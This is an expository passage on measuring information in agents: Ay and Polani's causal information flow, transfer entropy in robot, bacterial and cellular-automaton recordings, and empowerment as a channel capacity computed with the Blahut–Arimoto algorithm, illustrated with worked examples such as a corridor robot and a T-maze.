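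Schamberg and colleagues also separate effects by route. A birth control pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. Pregnancy is the mediator in this example. The direct effect of x compares the outcome under x with the outcome when the mediator still behaves as it would under x but the direct route receives X at its usual frequencies. For the indirect effect, the comparison is with the outcome when the direct route still receives x but the mediator behaves as it would under the usual X. Suppose X is a coin flip, the mediator copies it, and Y is the XOR of X and the mediator. Y is always 0, so X has no total effect, but its direct and indirect effects are 1 bit each. They don't add up to the total because none of these effects can be negative, so opposite influences can't cancel in the sum.

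Fixing the mediator by intervention gives a different kind of direct effect, one for each value at which it is held. When X, the mediator and Y are the only variables, Ay and Polani's flow and Janzing and colleagues' strength are both averages of these effects. The flow weights X and the mediator as if they were independent, while the strength weights each pair of values by how often it occurs. Neither measure isolates the effect of X when the mediator is not intervened on. Schamberg and colleagues applied their own measure to climate data and found that the warm and cool phases of the El Niño cycle had unequal effects on land temperatures in the Pacific Northwest.

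None of these measures distinguishes information that a variable adds from information that it passes on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three trains, where a delay to the first delays the second, which delays the third. The second train's total effect includes the delay it inherited, while its intrinsic contribution is only the delay it added.

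To separate the two, they write each variable as a fixed function of its parents and its own noise term. A variable's intrinsic contribution is how much learning its noise term reduces uncertainty about the target. This reduction depends on which other noise terms are already known, so they average it over all the orders in which the noise terms could be learned.

The corridor robot's controller adds no noise, so the lamp's intrinsic contribution to the next reading is 0. The flow with the present reading imposed was also 0, which correctly measures what the lamp adds to the information it received but not the lamp's effect on the next reading.

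Janzing and colleagues show that imposing a variable's parents doesn't always give its intrinsic contribution. Let the target be the XOR of two coin flips, X₁ and X₂. If X₁ has even a very slight effect on X₂, the rule requires imposing X₁, and the flow from X₂ to the target is about 1 bit. Without that effect, X₂ has no parents to impose and the flow is 0, so a negligible change in the system changes the result by about 1 bit.

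Their own measure avoids the jump but requires more information about the system. For example, a random binary digit can be encrypted by taking its XOR with a secret random key. The digit and its encrypted version are statistically independent, and setting the digit doesn't change the probabilities for the encrypted one. The digit's intrinsic contribution is still half a bit, because anyone with the key could recover the digit. If the encrypted digit were an independent coin flip, the contribution would be 0, but no experiment on the two digits alone could distinguish these cases.

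### What has to be known

Lizier and Prokopenko describe three ways to obtain the probabilities in the flow formula: intervening in the system, using knowledge of its rules, or, under certain conditions, calculating them from observations. The third method requires a set of observed variables that together account for every common cause and are not effects of the source, as well as data on all relevant combinations of values.

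Lizier and Prokopenko tested this on rule 54, a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that update together. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They imposed the states of the cell and its right neighbour, took the response probabilities from observations, and measured a flow of 0.523 bits from the left neighbour. The flow is well below 1 bit because the left neighbour matters only when the right neighbour is 0. It was about as strong in the repetitive background as in the gliders, the small patterns that travel across the row, because the same rule operates everywhere.

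They then treated the automaton as if two cells on either side might matter. Observation was no longer enough, because the automaton never produced all the combinations of five cells that the calculation required. Once they used their knowledge of the rule, they correctly found that the flow from two cells away was 0.

Sometimes no adjustment is necessary. If Y does not cause X and the two have no common cause, observing X and setting it give the same probabilities, as with the AIBO's random tilts. An agent that acts on what it senses is rarely in this position, but Ay and Zahedi (2014), in *On the Causal Structure of the Sensorimotor Loop*, show that it can still calculate some of its own effects without any outside view of the world. In their version of the loop, the action depends on the memory state m alone, and

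p(sₜ₊₁|do(aₜ)) = Σ p(m) p(sₜ₊₁|m,aₜ)

The agent has access to every term on the right-hand side of the equation. A similar formula gives the effect of the memory state on the next reading, and the agent can use it to calculate the flow from its controller to its sensor. Ay and Zahedi see this as a way to avoid a problem with real interventions, which disturb the system and may change the flows the experimenter wants to measure.

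Their proof requires every combination of memory state, action and the other variables to have positive probability. The corridor robot doesn't meet this condition, since its log lacks some combinations. Suppose it remembers the reading but does the opposite of its rule one time in ten. In front of the ordinary door, "near" still follows "near" nine times out of ten whether the lamp was lit or dark, and the formula gives p(near next|do(lamp on)) = 0.5. In front of the light-sensitive door, "near" follows a lit lamp nine times out of ten whatever the robot remembers, and the formula gives 0.9. The robot can now tell from its own log which door it faces, provided nothing outside its memory influences both the lamp and the door.

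## Transfer entropy in recorded robot behaviour

The robot that breaks its own rule one time in ten leaves a log that reveals what its lamp does. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), proposed a measure that anyone can calculate from such a log without a causal model. Transfer entropy is the number of bits that the past of one process, Y, adds to the prediction of the next state of another process, X, beyond what X's own past already provides:

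T(Y→X) = Σ p(xₜ₊₁, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [p(xₜ₊₁|x⁽ᵏ⁾, y⁽ˡ⁾) / p(xₜ₊₁|x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the last k states of X and y⁽ˡ⁾ for the last l states of Y. The formula is the conditional mutual information between X's next state and Y's past, given X's past. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it generally changes when X and Y are swapped.

When the disobedient robot is in front of the light-sensitive door, a "near" reading is followed by another "near" 82 times in 100. In 81 of these cases the robot lights the lamp and the door shuts, and in the remaining one the robot leaves the lamp dark but the door shuts anyway. Knowing only the present reading therefore leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the next one. An observer who also knows the state of the lamp can predict the next reading correctly nine times in ten, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. With histories of one step, the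 transfer entropy from lamp to reading is the difference, 0.21 bits. In front of the ordinary door, the lamp doesn't improve the prediction, so the transfer entropy is 0. For the robot that always obeys its rule, it is 0 at both doors.

The measured transfer entropy also depends on timing. The robot sets its lamp according to the current sensor reading, and at the light-sensitive door that reading depends only on the lamp's previous state. An analyst who tries to predict the lamp from the previous reading will therefore find a transfer entropy of 0, even though the sensor controls the lamp.

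Before 2000, researchers often used time-delayed mutual information to find which way information travelled. Schreiber compared it with transfer entropy on a simulated row of 100 sites, where each site's next value depended on its own value and that of one neighbour, so information could travel only one way. Transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling stayed at about 0 for every coupling strength. At one coupling strength, the sites settled into a rhythm that repeated every two steps. The delayed mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, while the transfer entropy was 0, because each site's past already predicted its next value. The sites were still coupled, so a transfer entropy of 0 did not mean that they were unconnected. Ay and Polani's copying and inverting processes show the same thing.

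Schreiber's last example was a recording of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. Delayed mutual information between heart rate and breathing was nearly the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath than the reverse. This fitted the patient's breathing, which came in bursts that seemed to begin when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber noted that both signals could instead be responding to a common trigger. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) later analysed heart and breath rates and found that the heart's influence depended entirely on the current state of the breathing.

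Transfer entropy needs only recordings, so it can be used where experimenters can't intervene, as with a sleeping patient's heart rate, which they can't set at random. It also doesn't require the relationship between the recorded variables to be linear. Lizier and Prokopenko describe it as a nonlinear extension of Granger causality, an older test of whether one time series helps to forecast another.

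### Three robots and a red ball

Lungarella and Sporns (2006), in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, applied transfer entropy to robots that look at coloured objects. They call this measure information flow, but they calculated it from recordings, whereas Ay and Polani use interventions.

The experiments used three robots. Roboto, a small humanoid on a pedestal, had a camera in its head and a red ball attached to the end of its arm. Strider walked on four legs among red and blue blocks in an enclosure about a metre wide. Madame was a simulated two-wheeled robot with a camera, in an arena of floating red spheres. All three had the same kind of visual controller. It computed a saliency map, which scored each part of the image by how strongly its colours should attract attention, and then turned the camera towards the part with the highest score.

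The sensor variables were the pixels of the colour images, the neural variable was the saliency map, and the motor variables were the movements of the head, legs or wheels. Besides transfer entropy, Lungarella and Sporns calculated entropy, mutual information, integration (the total statistical dependence within a group of variables) and complexity (which is high when parts of a group are specialised but still depend on each other). To calculate transfer entropy, they sorted each variable's values into eight levels.

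To break the link between sensing and movement, they replaced Roboto's live motor commands with commands recorded earlier. The head still moved realistically, but no longer in response to the camera's images. They compared five runs of 1,000 steps (about 100 seconds each) with and without this replacement.

With the loop intact, the robot kept the ball near the centre of its view. Entropy there was lower, and mutual information, integration and complexity were higher. These effects were much weaker with the replayed commands. Transfer entropy from image to head movement was highest at a delay of one step and faded at longer delays. Transfer entropy from head movement to image was also highest at a delay of one step. Only the red ball drove the head, but head movements affected the whole image, including the background.

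Replaying the commands greatly reduced or eliminated these transfers, though some transfer from head movement to image remained. This is good evidence that head movement affected the image, because the current image could not have caused commands recorded in an earlier run. The replay therefore works as an intervention, roughly as the random tilts did for the AIBO, and supports the causal interpretation much better than recordings of the intact loop do.

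Every ten steps, Roboto's arm normally jumped to a new random position. When the experimenters varied the interval, the peak transfer entropy from image to head changed with it:

| Steps between jumps | Peak transfer entropy, image to head |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 bits |
| 10 | 0.28 bits |
| 20 | 0.23 bits |
| 50 | 0.12 bits |
| 100 | 0.05 bits |

Recordings with a ball that never moved showed no significant transfer entropy. The camera and controller were the same throughout, and the head would have followed the ball if the ball had moved. Transfer entropy therefore depends on how active the loop is during the recording, as well as on how its parts are connected.

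Strider could also learn from a simulated sense of taste, which made red blocks rewarding and blue ones aversive until step 3,000, when the experimenters reversed the two. Before the reversal, transfer entropy peaked at 0.449 bits from the red pixels to the head and 0.447 bits from the head to the red pixels. Afterwards, the robot learned to approach blue blocks, and the transfer from red pixels fell while that from blue pixels rose to a peak of 0.412 bits. These figures come from one representative run. The experimenters could check the results for Strider's legs, because they knew how the controller steered them. An object on the right shortened the steps of the right legs, and the transfer-entropy map for those legs peaked off-centre, as expected.

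Changing a physical robot's body is hard, so Lungarella and Sporns used the simulated robot Madame. They kept the number of light receptors in its retina constant but varied how densely they were packed towards the centre. Transfer entropy between wheels and pixels was clearly higher in both directions with the densest centres than with nearly even spacing, although the robot behaved in much the same way. They attribute the difference mainly to the size of the object on the retina, since a dense centre magnifies it. With every retina, transfer entropy was higher from wheels to pixels than from pixels to wheels.

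Lungarella and Sporns conclude that an organism's movements and the form of its body create part of the statistical structure in its sensory input, which may make that input easier for a nervous system to process. The replay experiment supports the claim about movement well. The evidence about the body comes from one property of one simulated eye, and none of the experiments tested whether the extra structure helped a robot learn or perceive. Lungarella and Sporns also warn that unrecorded common causes can make any analysis of recordings alone misleading, and that a truly causal account would need interventions.

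### Prediction and causal effect

Lizier and Prokopenko compared transfer entropy with Ay and Polani's information flow in rule 54, the cellular automaton in which the flow from a cell's left neighbour was 0.523 bits. They calculated transfer entropy along the same connection in several ways. One version, which they call complete transfer entropy, conditions on the cell's own past and on the other causes of its next state.

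| Measure | Known or imposed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | the cell's last 16 states | 0.080 |
| Complete transfer entropy | the cell's last 16 states and its right neighbour | 0.193 |
| Complete transfer entropy | the cell's last state and its right neighbour | 0.521 |
| Information flow | the cell's last state and its right neighbour, imposed | 0.523 |

The low values come mostly from the repetitive background. Each cell there runs through a cycle of up to four steps, and its last 16 states are almost always enough to predict the next one, so the left neighbour's state adds almost no information. But the cell still depends on its neighbours. With only two possible states, it could not sustain a four-step cycle alone, and changing a neighbour would change what it does next. In the gliders that cross the background, a cell's own past predicts its next state poorly, and transfer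 entropy is high.

Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that transfer entropy measures predictive transfer, or how much knowing the source improves a prediction of the target, whereas information flow measures causal effect, or how much changing the source would change the target. They recommend first using flow to find the actual causes, then using transfer entropy with long histories to study how the system processes information.

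The order matters because transfer entropy can also be positive where there is no influence. In rule 54, nothing can travel more than one cell per step, but transfer entropy from two cells away was still positive because the distant cell was correlated with the real cause next to it. The transfer entropy fell to 0 after conditioning on the nearer cells.

The near-agreement between 0.521 and 0.523 bits depended on several conditions. The analysis has to include every other direct cause of the target, and should include only those past states of the target that directly affect its next state. In rule 54, there is one such state. The recording also has to contain the relevant combinations of values. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire when flammable material is nearby. If the recording never contains a short circuit near flammable material without another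 possible cause of fire, such as an overturned oil stove, transfer entropy can't reveal the link.

Even then, transfer entropy weights the source's values by how often they occur in the recording, not by how often they would occur under the intervention. The resulting difference is 0.002 bits in rule 54 but can be much larger, as in the XOR of two imperfectly copied digits. The two measures can also agree and both miss an effect, as they do for the robot that always follows its rule.

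A hidden common cause is harder to deal with because researchers can't condition on a variable they didn't record. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) compares two simulated systems with qualitatively similar transfer entropies, almost entirely from X to Y. In one, setting X and then Y confirmed the direction. In the other, a hidden variable drove both X and Y over long times, and setting X affected Y only on much shorter timescales than the transfer entropy suggested.

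### Influence that belongs to a pair

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) raised an objection in *Information Flows?* that applies even when there are no hidden causes. In one of their examples, X is a fair coin flip at every step, and Y's next state is the XOR of the present states of X and Y. This is the lamp with the toggle button, if someone flips a coin at each step to decide whether to press it.

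The lamp's past alone gives 0 bits about its next state. The lamp's past and the button's past together determine that state completely, so the transfer entropy from button to lamp is 1 bit. But the button's past alone also gives 0 bits, so adding the lamp's past second makes the whole bit seem to come from the lamp. James and colleagues argue that the bit comes from neither alone. They reserve "information flow" for information that comes solely from the source's past, and by that standard the flow here is 0 bits, although the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

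Transfer entropy can also understate influence. If two coin-flip processes determine a third by XOR, the transfer entropy from each is 0, although together they determine it completely. Conditioning on the other source raises each value to 1 bit, but adding the two values then gives 2 bits of influence on a variable with only 1 bit of entropy.

James and colleagues are right that the measure can't separate the contributions of different sources. Their criticism is weaker if the question is how much the button can do. A person who can see the lamp can control it completely with the button, and Ay and Polani's flow, with the lamp's present state imposed, is also 1 bit. James and colleagues suspect that this flow has the same fault. It does as a measure of where the information came from, but 1 bit is correct as a measure of what pressing the button would do in a given state.

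Later work has tried to treat joint influence separately. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) suggests attributing the bit in the XOR example to the pair of sources, and tries to define causal effect for sets of variables. *Disentangling high order effects in the transfer entropy* (2024) gives an example of how much the choice of other variables can matter. The transfer entropy between two processes is 0.32 when no other process is included, 0 when the analysis conditions on a third process, and 1.25 when it conditions on a different one instead.

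### What recordings can support

A positive transfer entropy means that the source's past helps to predict the target beyond what the included part of the target's own past can predict. To conclude that the source influences the target, one must also know that a mechanism connects the two and that no unrecorded cause explains the result. A value of 0 doesn't rule out influence, because the target may be too regular for the source to improve the prediction, the source may be determined by the target's past, or the source may matter only in combination with something else.

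The estimate itself can also be misleading. The formula never gives a negative result, so chance patterns in a short recording tend to push the value above 0. In simulations in *Identifying Influential and Vulnerable Nodes in Interaction Networks* (2024), some nodes had positive estimates although their true value was 0. *Speed, slope, and synchrony*, a study of how the leaders of human search teams affect their followers' speed, treats the size of a transfer entropy as arbitrary without a statistical comparison. Lungarella and Sporns took their baseline from long time delays, at which they expected no real transfer.

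Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, had six people chat with an operator who appeared on a robot's tablet and drove the robot by remote control. Eight sessions gave about 15 minutes of data. They trained a small neural network to predict the distance between person and robot, with and without information about the robot's movements from half a second to two seconds earlier. They measured transfer entropy as the difference in uncertainty between the two predictions. It peaked towards the end of forward movements, after which people tended to step back, and at the start of backward movements, when people tended to follow. The robot's turning had little effect.

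These reactions are plausible, but the operator could see the participant and was part of the conversation. Some of the robot's movements may therefore have been responses to a shift in posture or a pause that also made the person move. Having the robot move at random times would largely rule this out. Searching for peaks will also find the most influential moments in any recording, even if the robot's influence was weak throughout.

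Chen, Leighton and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* to measure transfer entropy in both directions for swimming bacteria, crawling worms and walking flies. They had more than 5,000 hours of tracks for bacteria, 600 for worms and 13 for flies. They reduced each track to two behaviours and two sensory states. A bacterium, for instance, either runs or tumbles into a new direction, and heads either up or down a chemical gradient. They corrected for limited data by repeating the estimates on smaller samples and extrapolating to an infinitely long recording.

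In a simple mathematical model of such an animal, they found that its success in navigating depends on both directions of transfer:

success ∝ A√T(S→A) + B√(T(S→A) T(A→S)) − C T(S→A)

A, B and C are positive numbers set by the other properties of the model. If sensing has no effect on action, every term is 0 and the animal can't navigate. If action has no effect on sensing, the animal may still navigate with some success, but the middle term, usually the most important one, becomes 0. Adding this term to a prediction based only on √T(S→A) reduced the error by 75 per cent in the model, but by only 12 per cent for real bacteria, 11 for worms and 9 for flies.

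The gains are modest, but they appear in three very different organisms. Chen and colleagues also grouped the tracks by how much time the organisms spent in one of the two behaviours. Bacteria that tumble often are already known to navigate poorly, so tumbling could account for some of the link between transfer entropy and success. However, some groups of bacteria navigated about equally well with different balances between the two directions of transfer entropy, which tumbling alone would not easily explain.

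In *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, Das and ten Wolde (2026) independently reached a similar result from models of single cells. If a cell senses changes over time as it swims up a shallow gradient, and responds weakly to its sensor, its speed up the gradient is proportional to the square root of the product of the two transfer entropies. Their detailed simulations of the bacterium *E. coli* agreed with this formula without fitted parameters.

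The two groups differ on how much history the calculation needs. Chen and colleagues used a single step, which in their model came within 10 per cent of the full-history value when control was weak and the surroundings noisy. In Das and ten Wolde's model of a larger cell that compares concentrations at its front and back, the single-step value could be very inaccurate. One reason is that the cell's velocity can be worked out from a series of positions but not from a single one.

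In shallow gradients, that larger cell stays closest to a chemical peak when the transfer entropy from its sensor's output to its later position is about 0.3 bits over the time that the output persists. When the transfer is higher, the cell responds so strongly to its sensor that it also follows the sensor's noise and drifts further from the peak.

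## Empowerment as the capacity from actions to sensors

Transfer entropy and information flow both depend on how an agent usually acts. If a robot almost always keeps its lamp lit, its information flow is close to 0 even at the light-sensitive door, which would respond to any pattern of flashes. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin and colleagues, introduced a measure that doesn't depend on the agent's usual behavior. It defines empowerment as the most information an agent could send to its own sensors if it could choose its actions freely.

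### The capacity of a channel

Empowerment is a channel capacity, a quantity from Shannon's theory of communication. A channel is a rule p(y|x) that gives the probability of each received signal y for each transmitted signal x. The mutual information between the two also depends on how often the sender uses each signal. The capacity is the largest value that any choice of frequencies can produce:

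C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x)

Suppose a sender has two signals, and the receiver gets the wrong one 11 per cent of the time. The uncertainty about the received signal is 0.50 bits whichever signal is sent, so the mutual information is H(Y) − 0.50. H(Y) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the sender uses both signals equally often, so the capacity is about half a bit. The light-sensitive door is the same kind of channel with an error rate of 10 per cent, and its capacity is 0.53 bits.

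Half a bit is a long-run rate. Shannon proved that a sender who spreads a message over many uses of a noisy channel can get it through almost without error at any rate below capacity. A thousand uses of this channel could therefore carry nearly 500 bits reliably. An agent that acts only once can't spread a message this way, so 11 per cent of its attempts still go wrong. For a single action, capacity is better seen as a measure of how well the agent can use its sensor to tell the results of its options apart.

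### The definition and its choices

For n-step empowerment, the agent performs n actions, starting at time t, and then reads its sensor:

Eₙ = max I(Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all joint distributions of the n actions

The number n is the horizon. Each sequence of actions is treated as a transmitted signal, and the final sensor state as the received signal.

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues draw the actions in this formula, like the AIBO's random tilts, from a random source independent of everything else in the system, so the actions do not respond to the sensor. They compare this to removing the controller and studying the body that remains. Empowerment is therefore Ay and Polani's information flow with nothing else imposed, maximised over the distribution of the actions. At the ordinary door, it is 0. The measure is open-loop because the random source picks the whole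 action sequence at once. A later action can depend on an earlier one, but not on anything the agent senses during the sequence.

An agent's influence counts toward its empowerment only if it reaches the agent's own sensor. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire. If the person never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to their empowerment. The sensor also determines which actions count as different. Turning a page with the left or right hand gives the same result if the sensor covers only the visible page, but different results if it also covers the feel of the hands. Counting only what reaches the sensor suits a measure that an agent might use for itself, but it makes empowerment a poor measure of total impact, because an agent with an empowerment of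 0 could still do great damage that it never senses.

Empowerment also depends on which sensor readings the received signal includes. At the light-sensitive door, each reading depends only on the lamp's last setting, so two-step empowerment is still 0.53 bits when the signal is just the final reading. It would be 1.06 bits if the signal included both readings. Klyubin and colleagues allow for such variants, but mostly use the final reading for simplicity.

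Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, explain why empowerment is defined as a maximum over action distributions. Without a controller there is no natural distribution of actions, and making all actions equally likely can understate the agent's influence. In their example, 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, even though the agent can choose between two outcomes. The maximum is 1 bit, reached by giving half of the probability to the last action and spreading the other half over the remaining 99.

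Longer horizons make the problem worse. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions: one keeps it in place and the other sends it into a trap it can never leave. Over five steps, only one of the 32 possible action sequences keeps it out of the trap. Giving every sequence equal probability yields 0.20 bits, while empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

Because empowerment is a maximum, it fully counts options that the agent would never take. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrate this with a footballer who has the ball in front of an open goal. The player could send the ball in many directions, so their potential empowerment is high. But a player who wants to score has only one real choice. Wilson and colleagues use "actual empowerment" for the empowerment that remains after preferences narrow the options. Without a qualifier, "empowerment" means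 potential empowerment.

### Counting cells on a grid

On an open grid, an agent can move to any of the four adjacent cells or stay where it is, and its sensor shows its exact position. Nothing is random, so the action sequence determines the final cell. The mutual information is then the entropy of the final position, which is highest when all reachable cells are equally likely. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment in any deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach.

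There are 4k cells exactly k moves from the start. Including the starting cell, this gives 2n² + 2n + 1 cells within n moves. The agent can end on the nearer ones by arriving early and waiting.

| Steps | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 4 | 625 | 41 | 5.36 bits |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 bits |

Empowerment depends on both the actions and the sensor. If the agent could not stay in place, it could reach only 25 cells in four steps, all of the same checkerboard colour, and its empowerment would be 4.64 bits. If it could stay in place but its sensor showed only how far north or south it was, there would be nine possible readings and its empowerment would be 3.17 bits.

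Going north and then east has the same effect as going east and then north, so the two sequences count as one. Klyubin and colleagues call a group of such sequences a "meta-action". Sequences with uncertain results also count as one if each sensor state has the same probability whichever sequence is taken.

Choosing all 25 two-step sequences equally often yields only 3.54 bits, because five of them lead back to the start and only one leads to each tip of the diamond of reachable cells. To make all 13 cells equally likely, the agent must choose its two moves jointly. If it chose them independently and reached each tip with probability 1/13, it would reach each diagonal cell with probability at least 2/13, because it can make the two moves in either order. The definition therefore takes the maximum over joint distributions.

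### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting is not enough when actions have uncertain results. In 1972, Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published a method for finding the capacity of any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs. It needs a table of p(s|a), the probability of each final sensor state s after each action sequence a, which has to come from a model or from experiments. The algorithm then runs as follows:

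1. Give each of the N sequences the same probability, p(a) = 1/N.
2. Work out how often each sensor state would occur: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a).
3. For each sequence, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/q(s)], which measures in bits how far its results differ from the average.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then divide them all by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the probabilities barely change. The capacity is then approximately Σ p(a) d(a), with d(a) recalculated for the final probabilities.

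Each update shifts probability from sequences with common results to sequences with unusual ones. For Jung and colleagues' agent with 100 actions, d is 0.01 bits for each of the 99 similar actions and 6.64 bits for the odd one. A single update raises the odd action's probability from 1/100 to 1/2, which is the best value. One update is always enough to find the best probabilities in a deterministic world.

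Noise makes the search longer. Suppose a faulty door always opens after a dark step but shuts after only half of the lit ones:

| Updates | Probability of lighting the lamp | d(lit) | d(dark) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.317 bits |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.320 bits |
| limit | 0.400 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.322 bits |

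Lighting the lamp has a less certain result than the other action, so the best distribution gives it a lower probability. In the limit, d is the same for both actions and equals the capacity.

*Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) notes that the underlying problem is convex, so the method cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. But every sequence must start with a positive probability, because each update multiplies the probabilities and a 0 would stay 0. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026) give a stopping rule in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*. If no probability grows by more than a factor of 2 to the power ε in an update, the result is within ε bits of the capacity. The number of updates needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε.

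The main difficulty is the number of action sequences. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten, and each update has to go through all of them. In Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states, the work per update grows with the square of the number of sequences, so making the sequences one step longer multiplies this agent's work per update by 25.

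Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, ran into this limit on a grid of only 5 by 5 cells. The grid's two food sources were eight moves apart, but they used a horizon of five because ten required too much computation. They also note that empowerment has no recursive formula, so a state's value can't be computed from its neighbours' values, as it can in reward-based planning, and each state needs its own run of the algorithm.

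Faster hardware helps only a little. Pinto and Ribeiro used graphics processors to study a channel whose inputs are strings of bits, and they raised the maximum length from 28 bits to 31, though they still couldn't compute some 31-bit cases. There are about 2 billion 31-bit strings, fewer than the number of 14-step sequences for an agent with five actions. In a deterministic world, a program can avoid listing the sequences by tracking the set of reachable states from step to step. With noise, different sequences usually lead to different probabilities, so merging them would change the result.

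### What the agent knows

The effect of an action usually depends on the state of the world. Suppose the corridor robot is equally likely to be in front of the ordinary door or the light-sensitive one. If it doesn't know which, "near" follows a lit lamp 70 per cent of the time and a dark one 30 per cent of the time, and its empowerment is 0.12 bits. If it does know, its empowerment is 0.53 bits at the light-sensitive door and 0 at the ordinary one, an average of 0.27 bits.

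Klyubin and colleagues call this average contextual empowerment. A context C is anything known about the situation that the actions cannot affect, and

E(C) = Σ p(c) E(c)

where E(c) is the capacity when the context has the value c. The agent may use a different distribution of actions in each context.

Knowing the context never lowers this average. An agent that knows the context can still use the action distribution that is best without it, so E(C) is at least I(A;S|C) under that distribution. Because these actions are independent of the context, I(A;S|C) equals I(A;S,C), the information that sensor and context together provide about the actions. This is at least I(A;S), the information from the sensor alone, which under that distribution equals the empowerment without a context. For the toggled lamp, knowing the initial state raises empowerment from 0 to 1 bit.

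This guarantee holds only for the average. When the robot learns that it is facing the ordinary door, its calculated empowerment falls from 0.12 bits to 0.

The most informative context is the complete state of the world. Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment "objective" when it uses this state as context, and "subjective" when the context comes only from what the agent has sensed and done. Objective and subjective empowerment are equal if the sensor captures the whole state. Because the full history of sensing and acting soon becomes too large to handle, they propose compressing it with a context automaton, a small state machine chosen to maximize contextual empowerment. The agent can evaluate this machine without an outside view of the world.

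Wilson and colleagues use "objective" and "subjective" differently. Their objective empowerment uses the true probabilities of each action's results, and their subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. They calculate empowerment for a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can enter either arm, where it stays for good, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is.

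At the start, each arm is equally likely to hold cheese or a shock, so "left" and "right" count as one action. Going to the cue is the second, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. After the agent has seen the cue, all three actions have different expected results, and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. If it enters an arm first, its empowerment falls to 0.

Wilson and colleagues gave the agent accurate beliefs, so by their definition its objective and subjective empowerment are both 1 bit at the start. By Klyubin and colleagues' definition the two values differ, because someone who knows where the cheese is would calculate 1.58 bits at the start. The cue lets the agent predict what each arm will bring but doesn't change what the three actions do.

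Inaccurate beliefs can make the calculated empowerment higher than the true value. A robot that mistakes the ordinary door for the light-sensitive one will calculate 0.53 bits of empowerment when it has none. The result that context never lowers empowerment assumes correct probabilities, so it does not apply here.

The choice of observations can also prevent empowerment from reflecting what the agent has learned. Wilson and colleagues warn that in a widely used software version of the maze, each observation includes the agent's position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

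### The best distribution is not a policy

The distribution that achieves capacity describes how an agent would have to act to put as much information as possible into its sensor. An agent that seeks empowerment instead compares the states it could reach and heads for those with a higher capacity. Salge and colleagues explicitly warn against confusing this behaviour with the capacity-achieving distribution.

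For Jung and colleagues' agent next to the trap, the best distribution for a single step assigns probability one half to entering the trap, because that is one of the agent's two distinguishable options. An agent that acted on this distribution would soon be stuck, whereas one that sought empowerment would stay out, since its empowerment in the trap is 0. In the T-maze, an agent that followed the best first-step distribution would enter one of the arms half the time, while one that sought empowerment would go to the cue.

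In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues had such an agent calculate the expected empowerment of the next state for each available action, then take the action with the highest value. They kept this simple rule separate from the measure, which ranks states but does not specify how to reach them.

Terminology in the literature adds to the confusion. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) introduces empowerment by describing an agent that executes action sequences drawn from the distribution being optimised. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses "empowerment" for a mutual information that has not been maximised, and calculates "maximum empowerment" separately with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

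*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls the mutual information under an agent's own policy "on-policy empowerment". It can never exceed the capacity and may be much lower. For the robot that always follows its rule at the light-sensitive door, it is 0 bits, while the capacity is 0.53 bits. Training can bring on-policy empowerment closer to the capacity, or lead the agent to states with higher capacity, but it can't change the capacity of a given state, which depends only on the available actions and how the world responds to them.

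Standard empowerment-based robot controllers calculate empowerment using small variations around doing nothing, but choose the action the robot executes by a different rule. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) object to this separation in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*. They use one distribution for both purposes, with the planned movement as its mean and the variations as its spread. Their robot still executes only the first action of the planned movement, and the variations around it remain hypothetical.

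## What the first empowerment experiments found

Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment between 2005 and 2008 on grids, evolving sensors, a pole on a cart and the AIBO robot. They used the same formula in every experiment, but each time they had to choose what the agent could do, what its sensor measured and how many steps ahead to look. The results depend heavily on those choices.

### Boxes and mazes

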